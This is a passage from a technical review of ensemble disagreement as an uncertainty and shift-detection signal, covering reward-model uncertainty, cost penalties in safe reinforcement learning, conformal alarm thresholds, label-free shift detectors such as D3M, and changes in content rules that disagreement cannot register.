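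- **Bayesian linear head:** one head produces both a score and a formula for its uncertainty, without any ensemble.

The experiments used three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The test was RewardBench, a benchmark of paired replies covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Each method gave every reply a range of plausible scores, and a prediction counted as confident if the ranges of the two replies did not overlap. The methods were then ranked by

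$$\text{RS} = \frac{CT}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{CF}{F + 0.2T},$$

where *T* and *F* are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and *CT* and *CF* count the confident ones among them.

The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but separate heads beat it on the smallest dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been trained on about 26 million preference comparisons. With a general-purpose starting model, adapters and dropout did better.

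This ranking only partly reflects the quality of the uncertainty estimates, because the score also rewards accuracy. A model that is right on 800 of 1,000 comparisons, and confident on half of its correct predictions and a fifth of its incorrect ones, scores 0.37. A model that is right on 900 and confident on the same fractions of correct and incorrect predictions scores 0.42, although its confidence is no better at separating right from wrong. Some of the benefit of a better starting model could therefore come from accuracy alone.

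The Bayesian head's uncertainty does not depend on which replies people preferred. For a reply with features *z*, it is

$$u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i (z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top,$$

where $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the features of the preferred and rejected replies in comparison *i*, *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a constant. Swapping the two replies leaves *H* unchanged, so reversing every label would reverse what the model learns to prefer but not its uncertainty. The formula measures how well the training comparisons cover a reply's features. It would not reveal that the labels were systematically wrong.

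Calibration was similar across methods, with an ECE mostly below 0.10. The calibration error of the predicted ranges was usually below 0.04, but this measure penalises only ranges that are too narrow, so a model that always gave a probability range of 0 to 1 would have no error.

All four methods build on a single pretrained model, so the comparison does not show whether separate pretraining would help. *RewardUQ* also evaluates them only on fixed sets of replies, not during reinforcement learning, where changes in the policy would also shift the distribution of replies.

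## Adding disagreement to predicted cost in safe reinforcement learning

A common method in safe reinforcement learning adds ensemble disagreement to the predicted cost, which steers the agent away from behaviour whose consequences are uncertain. The ensembles consist of dynamics models or cost critics, not violation models. But the experiments measure true costs, so they could in principle show whether disagreement tracks the risk of a violation.

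### The rule

Let $\hat c$ be the average cost that the ensemble predicts, *u* its disagreement and *d* the cost budget. The agent may act only if

$$\hat c + k\,u \le d,$$

where *k* sets how cautious it is. Suppose the budget is 10 and four cost critics predict costs of 7, 7, 11 and 11 for action X. Their mean is 9 and their standard deviation is 2. At *k* = 0 the action passes with a cost of 9, but at *k* = 2 the sum is 13 and it fails. For action Y the critics predict 9.4, 9.4, 9.6 and 9.6, with a mean of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. At *k* = 2 the sum is 9.7, so the agent may take Y although its predicted cost is higher than that of X. If all four critics underestimated Y by 3, its true cost would be 12.5 and the rule would still accept it.

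If errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation equal to the disagreement, a margin of twice the disagreement (*k* = 2) would be large enough about 98% of the time. Error shared across the ensemble lowers this figure. Ensemble A in the earlier comparison had a typical disagreement of 0.09 but a typical error of 0.20, so a margin of 0.18 would be large enough only about 81% of the time.

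Methods with dynamics models usually add the penalty to the cost of every step, so small penalties accumulate. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra 0.05 per step raises the accumulated cost by 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5. Their disagreement is in predicted positions and speeds, not costs, so *k* also has to convert it into units of cost. If *u* is the variance of a position, switching from metres to centimetres multiplies it by 10,000. A value of *k* that works for one robot is therefore of little use for another.

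### Why cost errors do more harm than reward errors

Many safe agents learn with a penalty weight λ, which sets how much reward they will give up to avoid cost:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q_r - \lambda\,(\hat Q_c - d)\big].$$

Here $\hat Q_r$ and $\hat Q_c$ are the estimated future reward and cost. Training raises λ when the estimated cost is over budget and lowers it when the estimate is under budget. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a small error in the cost estimate can therefore move λ the wrong way. If the true cost is 11, the estimate is 9 and the budget is 10, λ falls when it should rise, and the agent becomes less careful while it is over budget. Reward errors are often harmless by comparison. If every reward estimate is 5 too high, the best action still has the highest estimate.

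An agent that chooses actions with low estimated costs tends to choose ones whose costs are underestimated. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low. The lower estimate is 8 in three of the four equally likely cases and 12 in the other, so it averages 9. Wu and colleagues tested a standard agent for this effect by running its policy for 100 episodes and comparing the true costs with the critic's estimates. On both tasks they show, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the agent often exceeded its budget.

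Learned critics do not always underestimate cost. In *Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained a hopping robot with a speed limit at four fixed values of λ. The critics overestimated the cost at some values and underestimated it at others. Adding disagreement always raises the estimate, so it makes an overestimate worse. Their method instead averages an ensemble's predictions after dropping some of the highest or lowest. The number dropped depends on the measured gap between predicted and true costs, not on disagreement.

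Zhang and colleagues also describe an error that even perfect critics would not prevent. The budget applies to a whole episode from its start, but many algorithms, including that of Wu and colleagues, compare it with an average of predictions from states at all stages of past episodes. When Zhang and colleagues used such an average in their method, a walking robot's cost stayed far below the budget and a swimming robot's cost went far above it. Disagreement between critics cannot be used to detect this error, because their predictions may all be correct.

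### CAP: a penalty for uncertain dynamics

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CAP, a method that learns a dynamics model and plans with it. They prove that

$$J_c(\pi) \le \hat{\mathbb{E}}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\beta\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

where the right-hand side is an average over the model's simulated episodes and β limits how much the next state can matter for later costs. A policy that keeps the right-hand side under budget is therefore safe in the real environment. The proof requires *u* to be at least as large as the model's error for every state and action.

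In a small world, visit counts can provide such a *u*, but it is very cautious. For a grid of 64 squares with four possible moves, the formula gives 0.89 at 95% confidence after 100 tries of the same move from the same square, and the largest possible error is 1. Ma and colleagues note that a penalty this large may leave no permitted policy at all. In practice they use κ*u*, where κ plays the role of *k*, and adjust κ after each episode:

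$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \kappa + \alpha\,(\text{true cost} - \text{budget})\big),$$

where α sets the size of the adjustment. On 100 random grids, with a penalty based on visit counts, none of the 30 policies in each training run exceeded the budget. Without the penalty, about 10 of the 30 did. The average return was almost the same, at 0.494 with the penalty and 0.500 without it.

The next table shows results for two harder tasks. In HalfCheetah, a simulated robot must keep its average speed below a limit, and in Car-Racing, a car must not skid. Returns and costs are averages over the last ten training episodes. Violations are the number of episodes over the limit in the whole of training, which lasted 100 episodes for HalfCheetah and 200 for Car-Racing.

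| κ | HalfCheetah return | Cost (limit 152) | Violations | Car-Racing return | Cost (limit 0) | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 1588.0 | 198.1 | 80.0 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184.0 |
| 0.1 | 1774.4 | 179.9 | 70.0 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149.0 |
| 1 | 1092.9 | 111.5 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30.3 |
| 10 | −36.5 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52.0 |
| Adaptive | 1456.3 | 144.3 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93.3 |

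The adaptive penalty nearly eliminated violations in HalfCheetah and halved them in Car-Racing, with a modest loss of return. But only the Car-Racing result involves disagreement, because *u* there is the variance between several models' predictions of the next state. In HalfCheetah, *u* is the largest standard deviation that any one of five networks predicts for the next state. It can be large even when the networks agree, so it is closer to a measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

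In both tasks, a single network learns the costs, and *u* does not reflect its mistakes, as with the hazard classifier of Liu and colleagues.

The adaptive rule also depends on the true cost of each episode. A simulator that reports every skid can provide this, but an operator who monitors disagreement because labels are scarce would not have it.

### Conservative cost critics

Wu and colleagues apply the penalty to cost critics, whose disagreement is already in units of cost. They train four critics for robots with a speed limit and six for navigation tasks in Safety Gym. The critics learn from the same data and differ only in their starting weights. The agent then replaces the estimated cost with

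$$\hat Q_c^{\text{UCB}} = \text{mean of the critics} + k \times \text{their standard deviation}.$$

They set *k* by hand, to 0.5 on every task but one, where it is 0.8.

They varied *k* from 0 to 2 on three tasks and report the results as learning curves. Without the penalty, agents violated the constraint much more often, and on two tasks they were still over budget at the end of training. Costs generally fell as *k* rose, but a large *k* also limited the reward. Using more critics usually lowered costs a little.

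Much of the improvement came from another part of the method, which makes λ respond immediately to the estimated cost. It replaces λ in the policy update with

$$\tilde\lambda = \max\big(0,\ \lambda + b\,(\hat Q_c^{\text{UCB}} - d)\big),$$

where *b* is a positive constant. With λ = 5 and *b* = 10, an estimate 1 over budget raises the weight to 15 at once, and an estimate 0.3 under budget lowers it to 2. On the two tasks where Wu and colleagues compared them, agents with this correction and *k* = 0.5 had far fewer violations during training than agents without it at *k* = 2. Stable training therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as a large disagreement penalty.

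Another test ran the full method on an advertising platform that could change its bidding policy only once a week. The task was to maximise advertisers' payments while meeting each advertiser's target for return on investment. Over four weeks, the method brought in much more in payments than the four methods it was compared with. It also had the lowest rate of missed targets in the last two weeks. In week four its rate was 17.3%, against 19.5% to 23.1% for the others. None of the other four was the same method without the disagreement penalty, so this test does not isolate the penalty's effect.

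### Newer methods and changed dynamics

A robot trained in a simulator faces different dynamics in the real world, so developers often train it in many versions of the simulator that differ in physical properties such as friction. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for disagreement between these versions. At each step, several simulators predict the next state, and the cost rises by *k* times the variance of their predictions. The ensemble consists of simulators with different settings, so their disagreement reflects what the developers thought might vary.

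SPiDR kept costs within budget on all six simulated tasks with changed dynamics, while training on varied simulators without the penalty exceeded the budget on all six. On the three tasks used to test ensemble size, costs stayed within budget when the ensemble had at least eight simulators. The experiments by As and colleagues also included a real toy race car and a real four-legged robot, with five and ten trials per policy. Policies trained without the penalty met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the real machines, while SPiDR's policies met it in both. The car earned more reward with the penalty because it drove more slowly and did not overshoot its target.

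Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use disagreement between learned dynamics models to decide when a learning agent should hand control to a cautious backup policy. Their method, SOOPER, adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of what the backup policy would still incur, which includes a penalty for that disagreement. Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 6. If the estimate is 3, the agent may continue, but if it is 4.5, the backup policy takes over.

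In five simulated tasks, SOOPER used a backup policy trained under different dynamics and stayed within budget while it learned the true dynamics. It also stayed within budget in five training runs on a real race car, where it earned roughly twice the backup policy's reward. The method's guarantee assumes that the backup policy is safe and that the true dynamics always lie within a known multiple of the ensemble's uncertainty. The backup policy also limits the damage from a poor disagreement signal, because handing over to it too early reduces reward without compromising safety.

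*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) achieves low costs without using disagreement between cost critics. It uses an ensemble for reward but a single critic for cost. This critic predicts a distribution of costs, and the agent tries to limit the average of the worst outcomes. The method adjusts λ using the true costs of recent episodes, so errors in the critic cannot move λ in the wrong direction. Its average cost was below the limit on all ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks and was the lowest of six methods on seven. In a driving simulator with random traffic and a much stricter limit, every method exceeded the limit.

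### What fewer violations prove

A large enough penalty reduces violations even if disagreement is uninformative. In HalfCheetah, CAP with κ = 10 had no violations, but its return of −36.5 was worse than the −29.3 from random actions. In Car-Racing, Ma and colleagues found that a standard safe agent without a disagreement penalty learned to stand still and had a final cost of zero.

A fairer test would compare disagreement with a constant margin *m*. Adding *m* to the cost of every step gives

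$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t (c_t + m)\Big] = J_c + \frac{m}{1-\gamma},$$

which has the same effect as lowering the budget by *m*/(1 − γ). Researchers could therefore run the comparison by setting *k* to 0 and trying several lower budgets. If disagreement is informative, it should allow more reward at the same violation rate. In the example with actions X and Y, a constant margin large enough to reject X has to be more than 1, so it rejects Y as well. Disagreement rejects only X. This is an advantage if X really is more likely to be over budget, but otherwise the agent has rejected the wrong action.

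Neither Ma and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report this comparison. Their results without a penalty show that extra caution reduces violations, but not that disagreement adds it where it is needed. CAP's adaptive rule makes these two effects especially hard to separate. Even if *u* were the same for every state and action, κ would keep rising whenever the true cost exceeded the budget, until the agent became cautious enough.

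One result in the CAP table is weak evidence that disagreement is informative. In Car-Racing, raising κ from 0 to 0.1 reduced the final cost from 9.3 to 2.3 and increased the return from 26.9 to 35.4. One would normally expect a stricter limit to reduce the return. But skidding can slow a car down, so any method that prevents skids, including a constant margin, might increase the return. Here, a constant margin would mean counting an action as a skid at a lower predicted probability, for example 27% instead of 50%.

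As and colleagues use a theoretical example to prove that training on varied simulators can be unsafe. The example also shows how a disagreement penalty can become a constant margin. In one version, a safer action leads to a costly state with probability 0.6 and a riskier one with probability 0.7, but these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6 in every simulator. The simulators agree completely, so their sampled next states differ only by chance, with a variance of 0.25 for the safer action and 0.24 for the riskier one. SPiDR's penalty would therefore be almost the same for both actions, and slightly smaller for the riskier one. It could still make the agent safer, but only as a lower budget would.

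Comparing disagreement directly with cost error would be more informative than counting violations. Ma and colleagues do not make this comparison. Wu and colleagues come closest. For two tasks, they plot the critics' standard deviation and the gap between the conservative estimate and the true cost, both of which shrink towards zero during training. But the gap equals the error of the critics' mean plus *k* times their standard deviation, so it tends to shrink with the standard deviation even if the critics become no more accurate. Disagreement and error could also both fall during training yet be unrelated from one state to the next.

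On one navigation task, however, the curves show that the conservative estimate was not above the true cost early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to costs being rare in that task and therefore hard to learn. Critics that have seen almost no violations may all predict similarly low costs, so the disagreement penalty is small even when those predictions are too low.

A better test would run the same policy many times from each of several hundred states and check whether the critics' mean is further below the true cost in states where the critics disagree more. Zhang and colleagues already measure the gap between predicted and true costs along test episodes, and average it to correct their critics. The same measurements could show whether disagreement identifies the states where the critics are wrong.

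## Setting alarm thresholds without new labels

A disagreement score has no natural scale. A spread of 0.3 may be ordinary for one ensemble and extreme for another, so an operator who wants an alarm has to choose a threshold. *Conformal prediction* is a standard way to set this threshold using only familiar cases, and it needs no labels for this purpose. However, it controls only how often the alarm goes off when nothing has changed.

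### Conformal prediction

The operator sets aside *n* familiar cases that played no part in training, computes the disagreement on each and sorts the scores. For a chosen false-alarm rate *a*, the threshold is the score at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 cases and a rate of 5%, *k* is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score. The alarm goes off when a new case scores higher.

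The new case and the 199 old ones are *exchangeable* if every ordering of them is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one source. The new score is then equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. Ties can only lower this probability. With fewer than 19 old cases, there is no 5% threshold, because *k* would be larger than *n*.

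The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 199 cases that the operator might have collected. The true rate varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Even at exactly 5%, a system that takes 10,000 actions a day would set off about 500 alarms a day in familiar conditions. If 1% of the actions are violations, at least 400 of those alarms would be for harmless actions.

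The proof uses only the ranks of the scores, so it works for any score. An operator could replace the ensemble with a random number generator and still get false alarms on 5% of familiar cases, but that alarm would catch only 5% of violations. The guarantee is therefore not evidence that disagreement is informative. It also doesn't limit missed violations after a shift, when new cases are no longer exchangeable with old ones.

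### A safety filter for robots

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a conformal threshold to decide when a robot's predictions are too unreliable to act on. The robot has a *world model*, which compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how each action changes it. A classifier trained on labelled failures then checks the predicted states for failures. This can go badly wrong near hazards missing from the data. In one example, a simulated car drives into such a region, but the world model predicts that it jumps to a safe place, so the classifier does not flag a failure.

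To catch these predictions, Seo and colleagues train five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. This is an ensemble of dynamics models, not violation models. Each network predicts a mean and a variance. The disagreement *u* is the entropy of the combined prediction, a measure of its spread, minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The subtraction is meant to remove aleatoric uncertainty. The filter then replaces the classifier's score ℓ, which is positive for safe states, with

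$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell,\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where ε is the threshold and κ a positive constant. A negative result counts as a failure. If the classifier gives a state 0.8, the threshold is 2, the disagreement is 2.5 and κ is 1, the result is −0.5, so the filter treats the state as a failure although the classifier considers it safe. The filter lets an action through only if the robot could still avoid failure afterwards. Otherwise it substitutes a fallback action.

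The steps of one trajectory are not exchangeable, because each depends on the last. Seo and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole trajectories. In the simulations, they find the level that 95% of the steps stay below in each calibration trajectory, then apply the conformal rule to these levels. With at least 95% probability, a new trajectory from the same distribution then has at least 95% of its steps below the threshold. A trajectory of 100 steps can include five false alarms and still meet this standard. For the real robot, they had only 30 calibration trajectories and lowered both 95% figures to 90%, which makes the threshold the 28th smallest of the 30 levels.

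The first test used a simulated car and a dataset of 1,000 trajectories, all safe. The filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43% of the unsafe states. The conformal rule does not guarantee a threshold that detects failures as well as the original one did. Detection was also easier in this test because the forbidden region was exactly the region missing from the data, so the unfamiliar states and the unsafe states were nearly the same.

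In another version of the car task, the data included some failures, and disagreement helped only when these were scarce. With 50 random trajectories added to the safe ones, the filter's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe states) was 0.93 with disagreement and 0.84 without it. With 500 random trajectories, it was 0.97 either way.

In a harder task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

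| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Failure classifier only | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Classifier and disagreement | 20% | 72% | 8% | 37.7% |
| Classifier and largest predicted variance | 25% | 64% | 11% | 38.7% |
| COMBO (cautious learning, no uncertainty estimate) | 41% | 47% | 12% | 54.8% |

This is better evidence than most studies of disagreement penalties provide, because it partly separates how often the filter overrides actions from which actions it overrides. The filter that used the largest variance predicted by any one network overrode about as many actions as the one that used disagreement, but it had more failures and fewer successes. COMBO overrode more than half of all actions without preventing any failures overall. Disagreement therefore seems to be a more useful signal for choosing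 which actions to override. The comparison is imperfect because each filter also learned its own fallback actions.

Seo and colleagues used a real robot arm playing Jenga to replay 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with the disagreement filter and in 82% with the classifier alone. The classifier-only filter had a stricter safety margin, so this was partly a test against a constant margin. But the two filters were still not equally conservative, since the classifier-only filter overrode 8% of actions and the disagreement filter overrode 19%. Because all 50 sequences were known to end in failure, the test does not measure how often the disagreement filter would interrupt harmless play.

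Seo and colleagues caution that their guarantee covers the detection of unfamiliar predictions, not the robot's failure rate. A familiar prediction can still be wrong. As with CAP, disagreement about the next state does not reveal the classifier's mistakes.

### Calibrating something other than disagreement

Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, applies conformal prediction to an ensemble that estimates future reward from a fixed dataset. The method computes the gap between a state's estimated value and the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, then divides the ensemble's disagreement by a conformal threshold for these gaps. This makes disagreement comparable between tasks, but the false-alarm guarantee applies to the gaps, not to the disagreement. Upadhyay calls the result a global rescaling and notes that the coverage guarantee holds only at the moment of calibration because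 the ensemble keeps training. UNIQ averaged 85.2 across nine simulated robot tasks, compared with 81.6 for the method it extends. These scores measure reward, so they are not evidence about violations.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, do without an ensemble. One model predicts the next state, and a conformal bound on its error adapts to the errors the robot has recently observed. A shield subtracts an allowance for this error from the predicted safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle, and prefers actions for which the result is still positive. If errors exceed the bound at a rate δ, the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

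$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ allows for steps on which the shield finds no safe action. With δ at 2% and $\bar\epsilon$ at 3%, the limit is 4.9%.

This method limits the violation rate, which a disagreement threshold does not do. It can because the rule is a known, smooth function of the state, so there is no violation model that could be wrong. In simulations with friction, gravity and other properties outside the training range, the method generally had few violations and earned competitive reward. However, Kwon and colleagues warn of false confidence if the training data cover extreme conditions poorly.

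### Models trained to disagree

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, use the technique behind *ODD* in an alarm called Detectron. It trains extra models to match the deployed model on the training data but contradict it on a new, unlabelled batch. Doing both is hard when the new inputs resemble the training data, but easy when they are so different that the training data barely constrain the models' answers. Detectron raises an alarm when the extra models disagree with the deployed model more on the new batch than models trained the same way do on familiar batches.

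Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use such a model to put an upper limit on the deployed model's error, as *ODD* does. The *disagreement discrepancy* between two classifiers is

$$\Delta(h,h') = \text{disagreement on new data} - \text{disagreement on old data}.$$

If *h′* were the true rule, Δ would be exactly the rise in the error of *h*. Rosenfeld and Garg search for an *h′* that makes Δ as large as possible. If the true rule does not give a larger value, then

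$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}(h) \le \text{error}_{\text{old}}(h) + \Delta(h,h').$$

The argument for the assumption is that nobody chose the true rule to make this particular classifier fail. The assumption could still be wrong if the search misses a worse *h′*, or if the true rule is unlike any classifier in the search.

For example, suppose a violation model had a 3% error rate on old data, and *h′* disagrees with it on 2% of old actions and 15% of new ones. The upper bound on the model's error rate on new data is then 3% + (15% − 2%) = 16%. If the model flags 2% of new actions, the true violation rate could be anywhere from 0% to 18%.

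### D3M: sampling instead of retraining

Detectron needs the original training data and a new round of training for every check, which can be impractical for a hospital with private records. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, replace the training with sampling. Their method, D3M, works in four steps:

1. Train a classifier whose last layer outputs a normal distribution over the score of each class instead of a single score.
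2. Take a batch of familiar inputs and sample 5,000 sets of predictions for it. Record the largest share of inputs on which any set differs from the classifier's usual verdicts.
3. Repeat this for 1,000 familiar batches.
4. Compute the same maximum for a new batch, and raise an alarm if it is higher than 90% of the familiar ones.

The last step resembles conformal prediction applied to batches instead of single cases. But D3M draws all its familiar batches from one held-out dataset, so they overlap and are not exchangeable with a new batch. This makes the 10% false-alarm rate approximate.

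D3M also samples each input's prediction separately, so a set of predictions does not come from a single alternative model. If each of 100 inputs has a 10% chance of a different verdict, the average disagreement rate is 10% and the largest of 5,000 sampled rates is a little over 20%. If the chance is 20%, the largest is about 35%. The maximum therefore mainly reflects how uncertain one classifier is, and a violation that the classifier accepts with high confidence would hardly affect the score.

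Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The heart disease data come from different hospitals. CIFAR-10.1 contains new photographs collected to resemble those in CIFAR-10, and Camelyon17 contains tissue images from a new hospital. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm. The ordinary ensemble's alarm compares the entropy of its predictions on old and new data.

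| Data | Method | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases | 100 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% | – | – |
| | Ordinary ensemble | 13% | 32% | 64% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10.1 | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% | – | – |
| | Ordinary ensemble | 33% | 52% | 68% | – | – |
| Camelyon17 | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
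| | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% | – | – |
| | Ordinary ensemble | 14% | 26% | 82% | – | – |

D3M detected nearly every shift with 200 cases, but its results on smaller batches were erratic. With 50 heart disease cases, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across training runs. Detecting a shift is easier than measuring how much it harms performance. Camelyon17 was the easiest shift to detect, but agreement-on-the-line estimated accuracy poorly on the same dataset.

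These detection rates are probably higher than an operator would get. Nguyen and colleagues kept training until they had ten runs with false alarm rates below 10% on familiar data, and counted only those runs. An operator could make the same check before deployment. But the researchers also chose D3M's settings partly for high detection of deterioration, and an operator cannot tune an alarm on a shift that has not happened yet.

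They also tested D3M on the records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, with a classifier that predicts death within 14 days. When they trained the classifier on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added growing numbers of patients over 85, the classifier's performance fell and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives. When they trained it on records from before 2018 and tested it on later half-years, its performance barely changed and D3M raised few false alarms.

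### What the D3M guarantee assumes

The proofs cover an idealised version of D3M with two classes, and they assume that inputs are independent and that the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. This version finds the model that disagrees most with the deployed one, among all models in a given family whose error on the old data is below a limit. Given enough training data, the false-alarm rate stays close to its target if none of the models within that limit disagrees with the deployed one more often on new data than on old.

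Detection is harder to guarantee. Suppose one permitted model disagrees with the deployed one on 1% of old inputs and 5% of new ones, while another disagrees on 6% of old inputs and 2% of new ones. The first model's increased disagreement is a sign that accuracy may have fallen, but the maximum disagreement drops from 6% to 5%, so the alarm does not go off. Nguyen and colleagues prove that larger batches do not help in such cases. A more accurate deployed model makes these cases less likely, because the permitted models can then disagree with it less on old data.

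An alarm suggests that the old data are no longer enough to determine how accurate the model is, but it does not prove that accuracy has fallen. The paper's argument that accuracy has fallen applies only if disagreement between two models rises by at least twice the *total variation distance* between old and new inputs, plus a margin for error. This distance is the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs. The inputs on which the two models disagree are one such set, so disagreement can rise by at most this distance, and the condition cannot hold for any real shift.

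### From an alarm to a violation rate

Suppose a conformal alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate starts going off on 20% of actions. If a share *w* of the actions is unfamiliar and the rest are as before, the alarm rate is at most 0.05(1 − *w*) + *w*, so *w* must be at least 0.15/0.95, or about 16%. The operator still can't tell whether the unfamiliar actions are harmful. If exactly 16% are unfamiliar and 1% of the familiar ones are violations, the overall violation rate could be anywhere from 0.8%, if none of the unfamiliar actions are violations, to 17%, if all of them are.

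A batch alarm such as D3M's gives even less detail, because it either goes off or doesn't. In the hospital data, 0.82% of the youngest patients died within 14 days, compared with 7.82% of the oldest. If a fifth of the patients in a batch were from the oldest group and the rest from the youngest, the death rate would be about 2.2%. If all of them were from the oldest group, it would be 7.8%. The same alarm could go off in both cases. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, a daily check would also go off about three times a month when nothing had changed.

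The violation rate can change without triggering an alarm, even if the alarm works as intended. Across the half-years from 2018 to 2021, the share of patients who died ranged from 2.95% to 4.50%. The classifier remained about as accurate as before, so D3M was right to raise few alarms, but someone using it to track deaths would have missed that the highest death rate was about 50% above the lowest. If a violation model stays accurate, the share of actions it flags would show such a change, but an alarm suggests the model has become less accurate, which makes that share less reliable too.

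## Changes in the world that disagreement does not register

Some changes cannot affect an ensemble's disagreement at all, whatever threshold the operator chooses. After training, each member is a fixed function of its input, so the members' disagreement on an input *x* is a fixed number *D*(*x*). The average disagreement in deployment is

$$\bar D = \sum_x p(x)\,D(x),$$

where *p*(*x*) is the share of cases with input *x*. The correct labels do not enter this formula. If the rule changes while the inputs stay the same, which is a pure concept shift, $\bar D$ stays the same too, however many violations there now are.

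Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies break the company's rules and another 2% give advice on drug doses, which the rules permit. If the company bans such advice and users keep asking for it, the violation rate triples to 3%. Every violation model gives each reply the same score as before, so their disagreement does not change. Agreement-on-the-line and D3M have the same limitation because they use only new inputs and old labels. Retraining one of the models on labels made under the new rule could make disagreement register the ban, but this requires the new labels that disagreement was meant to replace.

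The same argument applies to dynamics models, which predict the next state instead of a label. If a floor becomes slippery, the same push sends an object farther. An ensemble that receives only the object's position and the planned push will make the same predictions as before, so the disagreement among its members will not change.

A change in the world usually alters some later inputs. For example, an object may slide into unusual places, where the camera records it. Disagreement may then rise, depending on whether the ensemble members respond to these inputs, which experiments can test.

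### A rewritten content rule

In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a policy change on 50,000 public posts from the social network RedNote. Moderators had sorted the posts into four risk levels by how strongly each post set men and women against each other. The revised policy added four exemptions, including ones for legal education and for factual statements about a single person. This changed the labels of 10,000 posts but not their text. A fine-tuned language model's average precision fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, and its average recall fell from 76.6% to 65.6%.

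Lu and colleagues did not measure disagreement, but the members of an ensemble that read only the posts would have disagreed equally under either policy. Because the exemptions could only lower a post's risk level, a model that kept to the old policy would now be too strict. If the new policy had been tighter instead, the same model would have been too lenient, and its disagreement would still have been unchanged.

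Lu and colleagues propose a moderation method that relies on moderators knowing when the policy changes. It labels each post by a vote among similar past cases, and moderators relabel the affected cases after a change. Its average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%. The method doesn't help if nobody announces the change, as when a harmless phrase gradually becomes a slur.

Another option is to include the rule's text in the input, so that the input changes with the rule. The argument from unchanged inputs then no longer applies, but guard models often ignore the text. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, paired 265 images with several policies each. Their score counts a pair of policies as correct only if the model blocks an image under the policy that forbids it and passes the same image under the one that permits it. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6 out of 100, and the best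 general-purpose model they tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 50.6. A guard that Song and colleagues trained on such pairs scored 72.1. If every member of an ensemble ignores the policy text, a new policy does not change how much they disagree.

### A slippery floor

*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) is the most direct test of disagreement under changed physics. In its simulated task, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. A frozen, pretrained image encoder turns each camera frame into a latent state. Khan and Šiljak used an ensemble of three dynamics models rather than violation models. They trained each one on 4,000 recorded episodes to predict the next latent state from the last three frames, the pusher's position and velocity, and the actions.

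They trained a small network to read the block's position from a latent state, because errors in latent states have no physical unit. They measured how far the predicted position was from the simulator's true one, in pixels (the block is 120 pixels across). They also recorded the *observed residual*, the distance between the predicted latent state and the one computed from the frame that then arrived.

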